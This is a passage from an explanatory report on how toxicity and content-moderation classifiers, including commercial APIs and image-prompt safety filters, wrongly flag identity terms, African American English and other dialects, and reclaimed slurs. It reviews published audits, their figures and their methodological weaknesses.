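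Calculating AUC separately for each term can hide the bias. Dixon and colleagues imagined a classifier that inflates the toxicity scores of all comments containing "short", whether toxic or harmless. Toxic comments with "short" still score higher than harmless ones with "short", so the AUC is 0.93, the same as for "tall". The bias appears only when comments with different terms are compared, because a harmless comment with "short" can outscore a toxic one with "tall". *Pinned* AUC therefore mixes the comments for one term with an equal number drawn from the whole dataset. In the example, it is 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for "tall".

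### Adding harmless examples

To repair the classifier, Dixon and colleagues added harmless text containing the terms with the most lopsided counts, enough to lower the toxic share of comments with each term to that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for comments of different lengths because short comments were more often toxic. By the rough figures above, "gay" alone would have needed around 3,000 extra texts, so it probably accounted for most of the 4,620 they added.

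The researchers took the new text from Wikipedia articles and assumed it was harmless. They checked 1,000 of the additions by hand and confirmed that 99.5% were. As a control, they trained another version of the model with 4,620 randomly chosen additions from Wikipedia. They trained each version ten times.

| Measure | Original | Random additions | Targeted additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive equality difference | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
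| False negative equality difference | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |
| Total difference in pinned AUC | 6.4 | 6.8 | 4.1 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

The targeted additions reduced the differences in false positive rates by 29% and barely reduced accuracy on ordinary comments. Random additions didn't help, so the improvement came from the identity terms in the new text, not its volume. But most of the bias remained. The total for 51 terms cannot exceed 51 in one training run, so the figures in the first row presumably cover all ten runs. In that case, the average term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the targeted additions and 10 after.

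Dixon and colleagues also chose the 51 terms by hand and measured success on very short, artificial sentences. They hoped later methods would not depend on a fixed set of terms.

### The bias returns in other sentences

Jigsaw trained its Perspective API, which scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1, on more than a million comments rated by people. No word list is known to have influenced those ratings. Jigsaw changed the API to weaken its associations between identity terms and toxicity, and published results for simple templates such as "I am [term]".

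Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, tested the changed service by putting each of 2,671 words from transcripts of three American news programmes into five new templates, including "We wrote [word] on the page" and "Did he say [word]?". They intended these sentences to be inoffensive even with an insult in the blank, since writing or reporting a word is different from calling someone by it.

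The researchers had judged 65 of the words offensive. Sentences with the other 2,606 words averaged only 0.11, so the odd templates alone did not cause high scores. But some inoffensive words raised the score of at least one template to 0.5 or more, including "gay", "Muslim", "Jew", "LGBT", "feminism", "African-Americans" and "women". Another 325 inoffensive words, including "Black", "queer", "Catholic", "she" and "toddler", stayed below 0.5 but scored clearly higher on average than a reference group of common words.

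The five templates were an ad hoc choice, and people rarely write that they "whispered Muslim to themselves", so the result doesn't measure how often Perspective wrongly flagged real comments. But it shows that good scores on "I am [term]" were poor evidence that the association had gone. Hede and colleagues compare this with attempts to remove gender bias from numerical representations of words, where the bias disappeared by one measure but remained when researchers tested for it differently.

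The errors also distorted a comparison between real programmes. Students rated 219 excerpts of about 200 words each on a scale from 1 (most civil) to 10 (least civil).

| Programme | Average human rating | Average Perspective score |
|---|---|---|
| *PBS NewsHour* | 3.9 | 0.17 |
| *The Rachel Maddow Show* (MSNBC) | 5.0 | 0.15 |
| *Hannity* (Fox News) | 7.1 | 0.33 |

People found PBS the most civil of the three, but Perspective rated it slightly less civil than MSNBC. In the transcripts, 196 PBS segments contained a word that had scored at least 0.5 in the templates, compared with 55 MSNBC segments. Many of these words concerned violence or sex, which news programmes have to report on, so identity terms were only part of the problem. Perspective also failed to detect much of the sarcasm on MSNBC.

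### An audit of five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2024. They sent about five million queries to Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. They could see only the scores these services returned, not the training data or the models' weights.

The texts came from four datasets. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments from news sites, and HateXplain contains short posts with a lot of explicit hate. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on implied stereotypes. ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written sentences that express prejudice without slurs. The first figure in each cell below is the false positive rate, and the second is the share of hateful or toxic texts that the service missed.

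| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / 33% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

One of these figures looks wrong. OpenAI's reported accuracy on ToxiGen was 70%, and half the texts were hateful, which implies that it missed about 54% of the hateful ones, not 33%.

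Every service flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts in HateXplain, where harmless and hateful posts share much of their vocabulary. On ToxiGen, where hateful sentences often lack that vocabulary, most services missed more than half of them. For example, one hateful sentence in ToxiGen links a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, without naming a race or using a slur. Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen, but it often scored them higher than the harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.83. A lower threshold would have caught more hateful sentences but also flagged more harmless ones.

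Error rates also depended on the group a text was about. The worst case was Google's service on ToxiGen, where the false positive rate reached 99%. It marked 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people as toxic. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless sentences.

The pattern was less stable for the other services. On Civil Comments, Amazon (0.85), OpenAI (0.72) and Perspective (0.86) all had their lowest pinned AUC on texts about LGBTQIA+ people. But on HateXplain, Amazon and OpenAI had their highest pinned AUC for the same group, so a ranking of groups from one dataset may not hold for another.

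### Measuring reliance on identity terms

Error rates may be high for a group because texts about it are harder to judge or have worse labels, rather than because they name the group. To test the effect of the name itself, Hartmann and colleagues swapped identity terms and left the rest of the sentence unchanged, replacing "gay" with "straight", for example, or "Muslim" with "Christian". They used 34 pairs of terms in 25,738 pairs of sentences built from the templates of Dixon and colleagues, and in another 9,190 pairs built from HateXplain posts.

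Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score in every service and in both sets of sentences. The effect was especially large for "gay", which scored 0.24 higher on average than its counterpart. Amazon's service had the largest gaps for Muslim and Jewish terms in harmless sentences, and OpenAI's had the smallest overall. Terms for Latino people often scored lower than those for white people.

Hartmann and colleagues give "black" as their leading example of a term that the services rely on, but this test only weakly supports this. The gaps for Black people were small. For instance, "Being Black is fun" averaged 0.31 across the five services, compared with 0.33 for "Being White is fun".

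A second method, SHAP, gives stronger evidence for "black". It estimates how much each word contributes to a score by hiding different combinations of words in a text and averaging each word's effect on the score over those combinations. "Black" and "queer" were among the five words or clusters of similar words that contributed most to Perspective's wrongful flags on ToxiGen. OpenAI's top five included "gay", "chinese" and "muslim", and 26 of Google's top 50 were identity terms. Because SHAP takes so many queries, the researchers applied it only to texts that a service had got wrong, so the results don't show how often the same words helped a service decide correctly.

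Google's false positive rates were very high, but swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" changed its scores less than Hartmann and colleagues expected. They suggest Google's system may have reacted to related words in the original texts.

Two of the researchers also read 928 wrongly flagged texts and sorted them by the apparent reason for the mistake. Neutral sentences that seemed to have been flagged only for the identity term made up 6% of Perspective's errors and 27% of Microsoft's, with the other services in between. Counter-speech, which quotes or refers to hate to oppose it, made up 6% to 9% of each service's errors. Reclaimed slurs accounted for 10% of OpenAI's errors, 6% of Amazon's, 4% of Microsoft's, and none of Google's or Perspective's.

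These are shares of each service's mistakes, so they don't give the risk that a service will flag a particular reclaimed slur. Calculating that would require knowing how many such posts the datasets contained. The two readers also thought that 13% of the texts counted as Perspective's mistakes, and 10% of OpenAI's, were hateful, so some of those flags may have been correct.

Positive words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" lowered the scores of hateful texts that the services missed, according to SHAP. Implied hate caused roughly a fifth to a quarter of the misses that the researchers read. Sometimes a service failed to recognise an unusual or disguised name for the group under attack, which caused 15% of Amazon's misses.

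We know of no word list used to produce the scores for four of the services. The exception is Azure Content Moderator, which Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* describes as having a built-in term list as well as trained classifiers. The FAQ doesn't specify whether the list affected the classifiers' training or their scores, so we can't attribute the service's errors to the list.

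Several of these services have changed since the audit:

- **OpenAI** shut down the text-moderation models on 27 October 2025 and replaced them with omni-moderation, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* reports a 42% improvement on an internal test in 40 languages, which is a different matter from how the model treats identity terms.
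- **Perspective** will close after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.
- **Azure Content Moderator** was already deprecated when the audit began, and Microsoft will retire it on 15 March 2027. Its replacement, Azure AI Content Safety, has no built-in term list, though customers can add their own.
- **Amazon** still documents toxicity detection in AWS's *DetectToxicContent*. It closed a separate feature, which checks prompts for safety, to new customers on 30 April 2026.
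- **Google** still documents its service in Google Cloud's *Moderate text*.

### When an identity term is useful evidence

Abusers attack some groups far more than others, so a group's name helps predict whether a post is abusive, and one could argue that classifiers are right to use it. In the HateXplain posts that Hartmann and colleagues used for their swaps, 85% of those with a neutral identity term were labelled hateful, as were 97% of those with a Muslim term.

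In the Wikipedia data, about 500 of every 100,000 comments contain "gay", and about 290 of those are toxic. A program that can check only whether a comment contains the word makes 290 mistakes on those 500 comments if it flags none of them, and 210 if it flags them all. Flagging them all is therefore more accurate, but it means flagging every harmless comment that contains "gay".

The share of comments containing "gay" that are toxic depends on where the program is used. If 2% of a website's comments were toxic instead of 9.6%, and toxic and harmless comments contained "gay" at the same rates as on Wikipedia, only about 21% of the comments with the word would be toxic. Flagging them all would produce nearly four wrongful flags for each correct one. Training data collected by searching for abuse can lead to the same mistake. The 97% for Muslim terms, for example, comes from a dataset with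 a lot of hate speech, so it is a poor guide to ordinary conversation.

Real classifiers also use the rest of the sentence, so how much an identity term should affect the score depends on the other words. If they leave it unclear whether the sentence is harmful, the term can legitimately decide the matter. A claim that Jews run the government repeats an old conspiracy theory, while the same claim about Christians does not. One of the HateXplain posts that Hartmann and colleagues altered contained almost exactly this swap, and the original should score higher. But "I am a gay man" is clearly harmless, and the frequency of abuse in other sentences that mention gay people is no reason to raise its score. Score gaps on plain, harmless templates are therefore better evidence of bias than gaps on real hateful posts.

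Using an identity term as evidence is statistically sound if the training data matches the text the system will check, and if the term affects the decision only to the extent that the rest of the sentence leaves it uncertain. Even a classifier that meets both conditions will make some mistakes in doubtful cases, and it will wrongly flag people who write about the attacked groups, often members of those groups, more than other people. Measuring only accuracy gives these errors the same weight as any others, although a lower error rate across the site does little for a user whose harmless comments are repeatedly removed because they mention being gay.

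The harm depends on how the website uses the score. Dixon and colleagues distinguish bias in a model from unfairness in its use. If a site deletes every comment above a threshold, a biased model makes it harder to discuss gay life there. If moderators read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner and other comments later. If the moderators publish the whole batch together, the reading order may not matter.

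## Dialects flagged as offensive

A classifier can also penalise people for how they write, even when they name no group. The best-documented case is African American English (AAE). Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Jigsaw's Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in AAE, a score of 95%.

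Part of the problem is vocabulary, because AAE speakers use some blocklisted words in harmless ways. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, describe a construction in which "ass" only adds emphasis. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the form of the N-word ending in "-a" in about 2.25% of tweets by people whose writing resembled AAE and 0.15% of tweets by people whose writing resembled white Americans' English. A blocklist containing only that word would flag the AAE writers' tweets 15 times as often.

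The error can then spread to harmless grammar and spelling, as it did to a street name in the two-group example. A model can learn to treat "finna", which means "about to", as a sign of harm if the people who say it also use the N-word more than others do.

Spelling alone sometimes seems to raise a toxicity score. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, compared "I can't forget you" with "Cant fuhgit you". The score rose from 0.03 to 0.76 in Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, and from 0.04 to 0.24 in Perspective. Neither classifier's training labels are known to have come from a keyword blocklist. One pair of sentences is also weak evidence, and "fuhgit" may just look like a misspelt swear word.

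### Estimating dialect from words

Twitter users rarely state their race or dialect, so all four teams relied on a statistical model that Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor published in 2016. Blodgett's team matched about 59 million tweets to census figures for the neighbourhoods the tweets came from, and the model learned which words were typical of areas with many Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents. Given a new tweet, it estimates how much of the language fits each of the four groups. Tweets with a high estimate for the Black group tended to have the grammar and spellings that linguists associate with AAE.

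Sap and colleagues counted a tweet as AAE if the model estimated the probability of AAE at above 80%, and Harris and colleagues required 90%. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber averaged the estimates over all of a user's tweets and kept only users whose average was at least 80% Black or at least 80% white.

A neighbourhood's vocabulary is an imperfect guide to a writer's race. Many Black Americans don't write in AAE, or use it only with some readers, and other people imitate it. Sap and colleagues checked this against a survey in which 4,132 Twitter users stated their race. The correlation between the model's AAE estimate and being African American was only 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

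The same word can raise both a tweet's dialect estimate and its toxicity score. Suppose someone tweets "finally home", then tweets it again with a friendly N-word at the end. The second tweet gets a higher AAE estimate and is also more likely to be labeled offensive. Comparing "AAE tweets" with the rest would then exaggerate the effect of dialect, because the words that cause the flags also affect which group a tweet is put in. Averaging over each user's tweets reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber acknowledge that the problem may have widened the gaps they found.

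### Labels that follow dialect

Sap and colleagues studied two of the worker-labelled Twitter datasets described earlier. Davidson and colleagues collected one using Hatebase terms, and Founta and colleagues collected the other mostly at random but partly with word lists. In the Davidson dataset, the AAE estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" but a slightly negative correlation with "hate speech". In the Founta dataset, the correlation was 0.36 with "abusive" and 0.14 with "hateful".

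To test whether a single word was responsible for the correlations, Sap and colleagues recalculated them once for each word in the vocabulary, leaving out the tweets that contained that word. All the correlations held except the one for "hateful" in the Founta dataset, which fell to 0.05 without the "-a" forms of the N-word. The test rules out any single word as the cause of the other correlations, but not several words acting together, because removing one leaves the rest.

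Next they trained a classifier on each dataset and measured its errors on tweets they had held back.

| Training data and label | False positive rate, AAE | False positive rate, white-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Hatebase dataset, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta dataset, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first classifier's bias towards flagging AAE tweets did not show in its accuracy, which was 94.3% on AAE tweets and only 87.5% on white-aligned ones. This was presumably because workers had labelled so many of the AAE tweets offensive that flagging one usually matched its label. The classifier also missed more of the white-aligned tweets that workers had labelled hateful or offensive, passing 7.9% of them compared with 1.1% for AAE.

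These figures are calculated as if the workers' labels were all correct. If a worker wrongly labeled a harmless AAE tweet offensive, flagging that tweet counts as correct, so the real false positive rate for AAE could be higher than reported.

The classifiers also scored the groups' tweets differently on data from outside their training sets. The one trained on the Hatebase dataset gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. For survey participants, whose race was identified without the dialect model, the averages were 20.0% for tweets by African Americans and 13.5% for tweets by white people. The ratio is smaller, 1.5 instead of 2.1. The dialect model may exaggerate the gap, or African American participants may often have tweeted in other varieties of English.

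To test the labels themselves, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. One group of workers saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third saw the tweet and its author's likely race. Five workers in each group judged every tweet. The table shows how often they answered "yes" for the AAE tweets.

| What the workers saw | Could offend someone | Offends me |
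|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first row were statistically significant except the one for dialect in the last column. The tweets were the same in every row, so the fall can't come from their content. But the added instructions told workers that some words, including the "-a" form of the N-word, are harmless in AAE, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from workers reconsidering the tweets and how much from following that hint. Some may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Garg and colleagues warn that mentioning an author's race can feed annotators' biases instead of reducing them.

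Ratings also vary with the workers' own attitudes. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compares ratings of AAE, anti-Black content and vulgar words. According to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. No word list is known to have influenced those ratings.

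### Comparing tweets that contain the same word

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber tested five training datasets. Two were the ones Sap and colleagues used, and the third was by Waseem and Hovy. Zeerak Waseem drew the fourth, a smaller set, from the same searches as the third and had activists label it. Jennifer Golbeck and colleagues made the fifth and labelled the tweets themselves. Keywords had helped choose the tweets in all five datasets, but people had supplied every label.

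The researchers trained a simple word-based classifier on each of the five datasets. They then applied the classifiers to repeated random samples from 1.1 million tweets by AAE writers and 14.5 million by white-aligned writers.

| Training data | Share chosen with keywords | Predicted label | AAE writers | White-aligned writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | All | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
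| Waseem | All | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Davidson and colleagues (2017) | All | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| | | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Golbeck and colleagues | All | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Founta and colleagues | One eighth | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| | | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

The activists' labels were no better than the others. The classifier trained on them predicted sexism about twice as often for AAE writers' tweets as for white-aligned tweets. Racism, in the Waseem and Hovy data, was the only harmful label that any classifier gave significantly more often to white-aligned tweets, and it was very rare for both groups.

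The second test compared only tweets containing the "-a" form of the N-word. The gaps mostly shrank, and some reversed. The classifier trained on the Hatebase dataset labelled 58% of the AAE writers' tweets hate speech, compared with 65% of the white-aligned writers' tweets. It labelled nearly all the rest offensive, so it flagged almost every tweet with the word, whoever wrote it, much as a blocklist would. The Founta classifier did the same. A similar comparison for "bitch" also produced mostly small gaps, but the Founta classifier labelled 7.4% of the AAE writers' tweets hateful, compared with 2.7% of the white-aligned writers' tweets.

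These two words account for only part of the overall gap. The Hatebase classifier flagged 22.2% of AAE writers' tweets as hateful or offensive, and 8.4% of white-aligned writers' tweets, a gap of 13.8 percentage points. "Bitch" appears in 1.7% of AAE writers' tweets and 0.5% of white-aligned writers' tweets. If the classifier flags every tweet with either word, the two words account for at most 3.3 points of the gap. Without those tweets, it would still flag about 19% of AAE writers' tweets and 8% of white-aligned writers' tweets. The rest of the gap must come from other swear words, harmless features of AAE, or real differences in what people wrote.

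Harris and colleagues tried to separate the effects of swearing from those of grammar. They trained one classifier on the Hatebase dataset and another on part of the Founta dataset, and ran both on 50,000 AAE tweets. They then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 tweets with milder words of similar meaning, such as "man" for the N-word.

| Classifier and label | Original tweets | Reworded tweets |
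|---|---|---|
| Hatebase, "offensive" | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Hatebase, "hate speech" | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Founta, "abusive" | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta, "hateful" | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Swear words clearly matter, but most tweets labeled "offensive" kept that label after being reworded to remove them. In a check of 50 reworded tweets, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Even if the Hatebase classifier labeled every failed rewording offensive, it must have done the same for about half of the successful ones. Some of those labels were correct, since "Brittany dry butt", for example, is still an insult.

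To study grammar, Harris and colleagues listed words and phrases typical of African American English. The Hatebase classifier called 28.5% of all 50,000 tweets offensive, compared with 28.3% of those with auxiliary verbs such as "finna", 27.9% of those with forms such as "he be", and 28.7% of those with markers such as "ain't". Harris and colleagues concluded that these kinds of grammar had little effect.

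This evidence is weaker than it looks because every tweet in the comparison was in AAE, so a tweet without "finna" probably contained some other feature of the dialect. The figures show that these phrases add little to the score within AAE, but they don't show whether AAE grammar raises the score compared with the same message in Standard American English. Harris and colleagues recommend that comparison as future work.

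### Real differences in content

The AAE tweets may really have contained more offensive content, which would make the gaps correct, and the researchers can't rule this out. Sap and colleagues stated in a footnote that they assumed the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber had no reliable labels for the tweets they tested, so they could not calculate error rates, and they conceded that real differences might explain part of their result.

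The reply is strongest if "offensive" just means "contains swearing". A website that bans swearing is applying its rule correctly when it flags people who swear more at a higher rate, although it may want to reconsider a rule that treats friendly words as misconduct. The reply is much weaker for hate speech, because a greeting between friends doesn't attack anyone, however often people use it.

It also can't explain why workers judged the same tweets differently once they knew the dialect. It doesn't easily explain the false positive rates of 46% and 9% either, because those rates exclude tweets that workers had labelled offensive. The remaining tweets could still differ in offensiveness if the AAE tweets among them were closer to the borderline.

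Resende and colleagues controlled for content in other ways. They ran their comparisons with and without texts containing any of 363 swear words, and found no significant difference. They also used YouTube reviews of acclaimed films, in which one person talks about a fixed subject. Most of the toxicity classifiers gave higher scores to texts with expressions from a dictionary of Black American speech, though for Detoxify the gap in the film reviews was negligible.

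However, those expressions are a poor measure of dialect. In the study, they appeared about 1.03 times per sentence both in reviews by speakers the researchers took to be African American and in reviews by everyone else. Many must be ordinary words that also have a meaning in AAE. The film reviews are therefore weak evidence about AAE speakers. A better test would be to write one message in two dialects and compare the scores.

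### The same request in six varieties of English

Kim, Choi and Kim did this in *Not Safe for All* (August 2026) for the safety filters of image generators, which turn a written request, or prompt, into a picture. They started with 2,216 harmful prompts from an existing benchmark and 2,400 harmless ones based on photo captions, all in Standard American English. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rewrote each prompt in AAE, Chicano English (a variety influenced by Spanish), Singaporean English, Indian English and Jamaican English, producing 23,080 dialect prompts, each paired with its original.

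Three filters checked the text of the prompts, and a list played a different part in each:

- **NSFW-T** is an open-source classifier. According to Hugging Face's *Fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa-base for NSFW Classification*, its developer trained it on 14,317 Reddit posts to find "inappropriate and unprofessional" text. How the posts got their labels is undocumented, and no list is known to have been involved.
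- **Latent Guard** does depend on a list. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Guard*, began with 578 harmful concepts, such as "murder", and had a language model write unsafe prompts around each one. The model then made a safe version of each prompt by taking the concept out, so that "a man gets murdered" became "a man gets kissed". Training pulls the numerical representation of an unsafe prompt towards its concept and pushes the safe version away. The finished filter blocks any prompt that comes too close to a listed concept, even if the word itself is missing.
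- **OpenAI's moderation service** is proprietary. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe how people labelled the data for an earlier version. OpenAI had selected much of the text from its own traffic, partly at random and partly by the existing model's scores, and added machine-written examples. No word list is known to have set the labels for either version.

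Latent Guard's training labels are similar to labels made from a keyword blocklist, because a prompt counted as unsafe if a language model had written it around a concept on a list.

| Variety of English | Harmless prompts flagged, NSFW-T | Harmless prompts flagged, Latent Guard | Harmful prompts flagged, Latent Guard | Harmful prompts flagged, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 3.8% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
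| AAE | 32.4% | 8.1% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 2.8% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 8.6% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 1.3% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 6.5% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T's false positive rate doubled for African American English (AAE) and nearly tripled for Chicano English. In one example, a description of an unmade bed and an open laptop scored 0.07 in Standard American English and 0.69 in AAE, above the filter's threshold of 0.5. The AAE version has spellings such as "sittin'" and "da window", but no swear words or slurs.

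A filter might wrongly flag any unfamiliar text, not just dialect. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typos to each original prompt until it was as far from the original as the dialect version was, according to the text encoder (the part of an image generator that turns a prompt into numbers). The typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a percentage point, so unfamiliar spelling doesn't explain its increase for AAE and Chicano English. Unfamiliar spelling does explain most of Latent Guard's increase for AAE, since typos alone raised the false positive rate by 3.1 points, compared with 4.3 for the dialect.

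The typo test doesn't control for informality, because typos don't make a prompt more casual and the translations often did. A skateboarder's "dynamic jump trick" became "a sick jump trick and stuff" in AAE, and the score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. The lights of a train were "all glowing and stuff" in Chicano English. NSFW-T's developer trained it to find unprofessional text, so it may have reacted to slang and informality that any American might use. Rewriting the prompts in casual Standard American English would have tested this. Even if informality explains the higher scores, it doesn't justify blocking a picture of a train.

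Kim and colleagues also describe Latent Guard as over-flagging harmful prompts in dialect. "Over-flagging" is an odd term for this, since a filter should flag harmful prompts, and Latent Guard caught more of them when they were written in dialect. The result still shows that dialect changes the score when the request stays the same.

OpenAI's service, by contrast, flagged at most 0.3% of the harmless prompts in any variety, but it missed more of the harmful ones in AAE and Jamaican English. Typos accounted for part of this difference too, and the remaining drop in detection was about two percentage points for each dialect. Overall detection was low partly because the service looks mainly for hate, sex and violence. More than a third of the "harmful" prompts concerned cartoon characters, logos or political subjects, and it would have little reason to flag many of those. In a smaller test,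 the service also caught fewer harmful prompts in Bavarian than in Standard German (24% against 32%), and slightly fewer in Egyptian Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic.

The image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, produced about equally harmful pictures for every variety. But PromptGuard, which adds a learned safety instruction to the prompt, spoiled the pictures for 20% of harmless standard prompts and between 40% and 50% of harmless dialect ones, by a rough measure of how well the picture matched the request. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the picture away from harmful content during generation, showed no such gap for harmless prompts. No blocklist is known to have shaped either method.

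Machine translation is the main weakness of the audit. Kim and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate the prompts back into Standard American English, and an automated judge found the same content in 98.5% of the pairs, which is good evidence that the requests kept their meaning. But no native speakers checked the dialect versions, so some may be closer to a caricature of AAE than to what an AAE speaker would type.

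### Retraining with dialect examples

Kim and colleagues then retrained a classifier of the same type as NSFW-T on their own prompts, changing the share of dialect examples but keeping the total the same. They compared three methods. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples, so a rare dialect hardly affects it. Balanced sampling also minimises the average error, but draws equally from 12 groups (harmful and harmless prompts in each of the six varieties), which repeats the rare examples more often. The third method adds a worst-group objective. It minimises

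max over groups g of (average error in group g),

so that training concentrates on whichever group the classifier currently handles worst.

| Standard American share of training data | Method | Accuracy for the worst group | Average gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Ordinary | 68.2% | 11.5 points |
| 99.5% | Ordinary | 84.6% | 5.2 points |
| 99.5% | Balanced sampling | 90.8% | 3.0 points |
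| 99.5% | Balanced sampling and worst-group objective | 91.5% | 2.9 points |
| 99% | Ordinary | 99.5% | 0.1 points |
| One sixth | Ordinary | 99.95% | 0.0 points |

When 99.5% of the prompts were standard, most of the improvement came from balanced sampling, and the worst-group objective added almost nothing. Results varied a lot between the ten training runs, so even the benefit of balanced sampling is uncertain. The number of dialect examples mattered far more. Making 1% of the roughly 4,150 training prompts dialect prompts, or about eight for each dialect, was enough to remove almost the whole gap.

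Eight examples are unlikely to fix a social media filter. Nearly perfect accuracy suggests the task was easy. GPT-5.4 had expanded the harmless captions with photographic terms such as "35mm lens", while the harmful prompts came from another source, so a classifier could do well by learning to recognise the camera terms.

Each dialect prompt also kept the original prompt's label, so a harmless request was still labeled harmless in AAE. The Twitter datasets have no such safeguard. AAE was already over-represented in the Hatebase dataset, yet classifiers trained on that dataset still had some of the largest gaps. Adding more AAE tweets labeled by the same workers would probably have strengthened the association. Sabadin and colleagues similarly observe that AAE is a variety of English, the language with the most training data, so a shortage of data can't be the whole problem.

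Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried to weaken the association between AAE and toxicity labels during training instead. They trained a classifier to detect toxic text using human-labelled hate speech data, with a second training goal that discouraged it from relying on signs of AAE. This substantially reduced the false positive rate for AAE and barely affected overall performance. The method doesn't correct the labels, so the classifier still trains on harmless AAE tweets that workers labelled offensive.

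## Reclaimed slurs

Reclamation is the friendly or proud use of a slur, usually by members of the group it targets. Jusińska (2021) summarises the philosopher Robin Jeshion's distinction between two kinds. In pride reclamation, people adopt the slur as a name for their group, as many have done with "queer", to show pride in belonging openly and to change how everyone else sees the group. In insular reclamation, members use the slur among themselves to show camaraderie, as when Black friends greet each other with the N-word, and may not be trying to change outsiders' views.

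Proud uses of a reclaimed slur are usually easier to recognise in writing than friendly ones, because the writer displays the pride. When friends greet each other with a slur, the only sign of friendliness may be their relationship, which the text doesn't record.

### Why no word list can separate the two uses

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis et al., 2026) collects posts containing slurs that some communities have reclaimed. One post says, "I'm a big black b*tch and I love it!" Another says, "B*tch, you haven't played sports a day in your life". (The researchers added the asterisks.) A blocklist flags both posts or neither, depending on whether it includes the word. Perspective, which scores the whole text, did even worse on this pair. The reported gaps between its scores and people's judgements imply that it gave the proud post at least 0.55 out of 1 for "identity attack" and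 the insult at most 0.27.

A blocklist of phrases or even whole sentences, instead of single words, would still mislabel text when the same wording is friendly from one writer and hostile from another. Friends, for example, tease each other with phrases that strangers use as insults.

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, measured how much it matters who writes a slur. They started with three million tweets by about 3,000 people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, and picked tweets that used a slur, apparently without contempt, and that the classifier Detoxify had scored as highly toxic. They replaced the slurs with blanks to make 109 templates, such as "intergenerational [SLUR] friendships are soooo important". They then filled each blank with eight slurs in turn, including "queer", "dyke"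 and "sissy", to create the dataset QueerReclaimLex. A list of slurs determined which tweets could be included, but people supplied the labels.

Six transgender or non-binary annotators labelled the sentences, with two judging each one. They judged it once as if the author belonged to the group the slur targets (the in-group) and once as if the author did not. They labelled 15.5% of the sentences harmful when they assumed an in-group author and 82.4% when they assumed an outsider.

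Part of that gap comes from the instructions. Nine of the eleven criteria in the researchers' definition of harm applied only to outsiders, so the annotators had few grounds to call an in-group post harmful. Still, a text-only system must give the same sentence the same label whoever wrote it, so it can't match both sets of labels.

### Older models and harmless in-group uses

Dorn and colleagues tested two toxicity classifiers, Detoxify and Perspective, and three language models that are now several generations old. None of the five is known to have been trained on labels from a blocklist.

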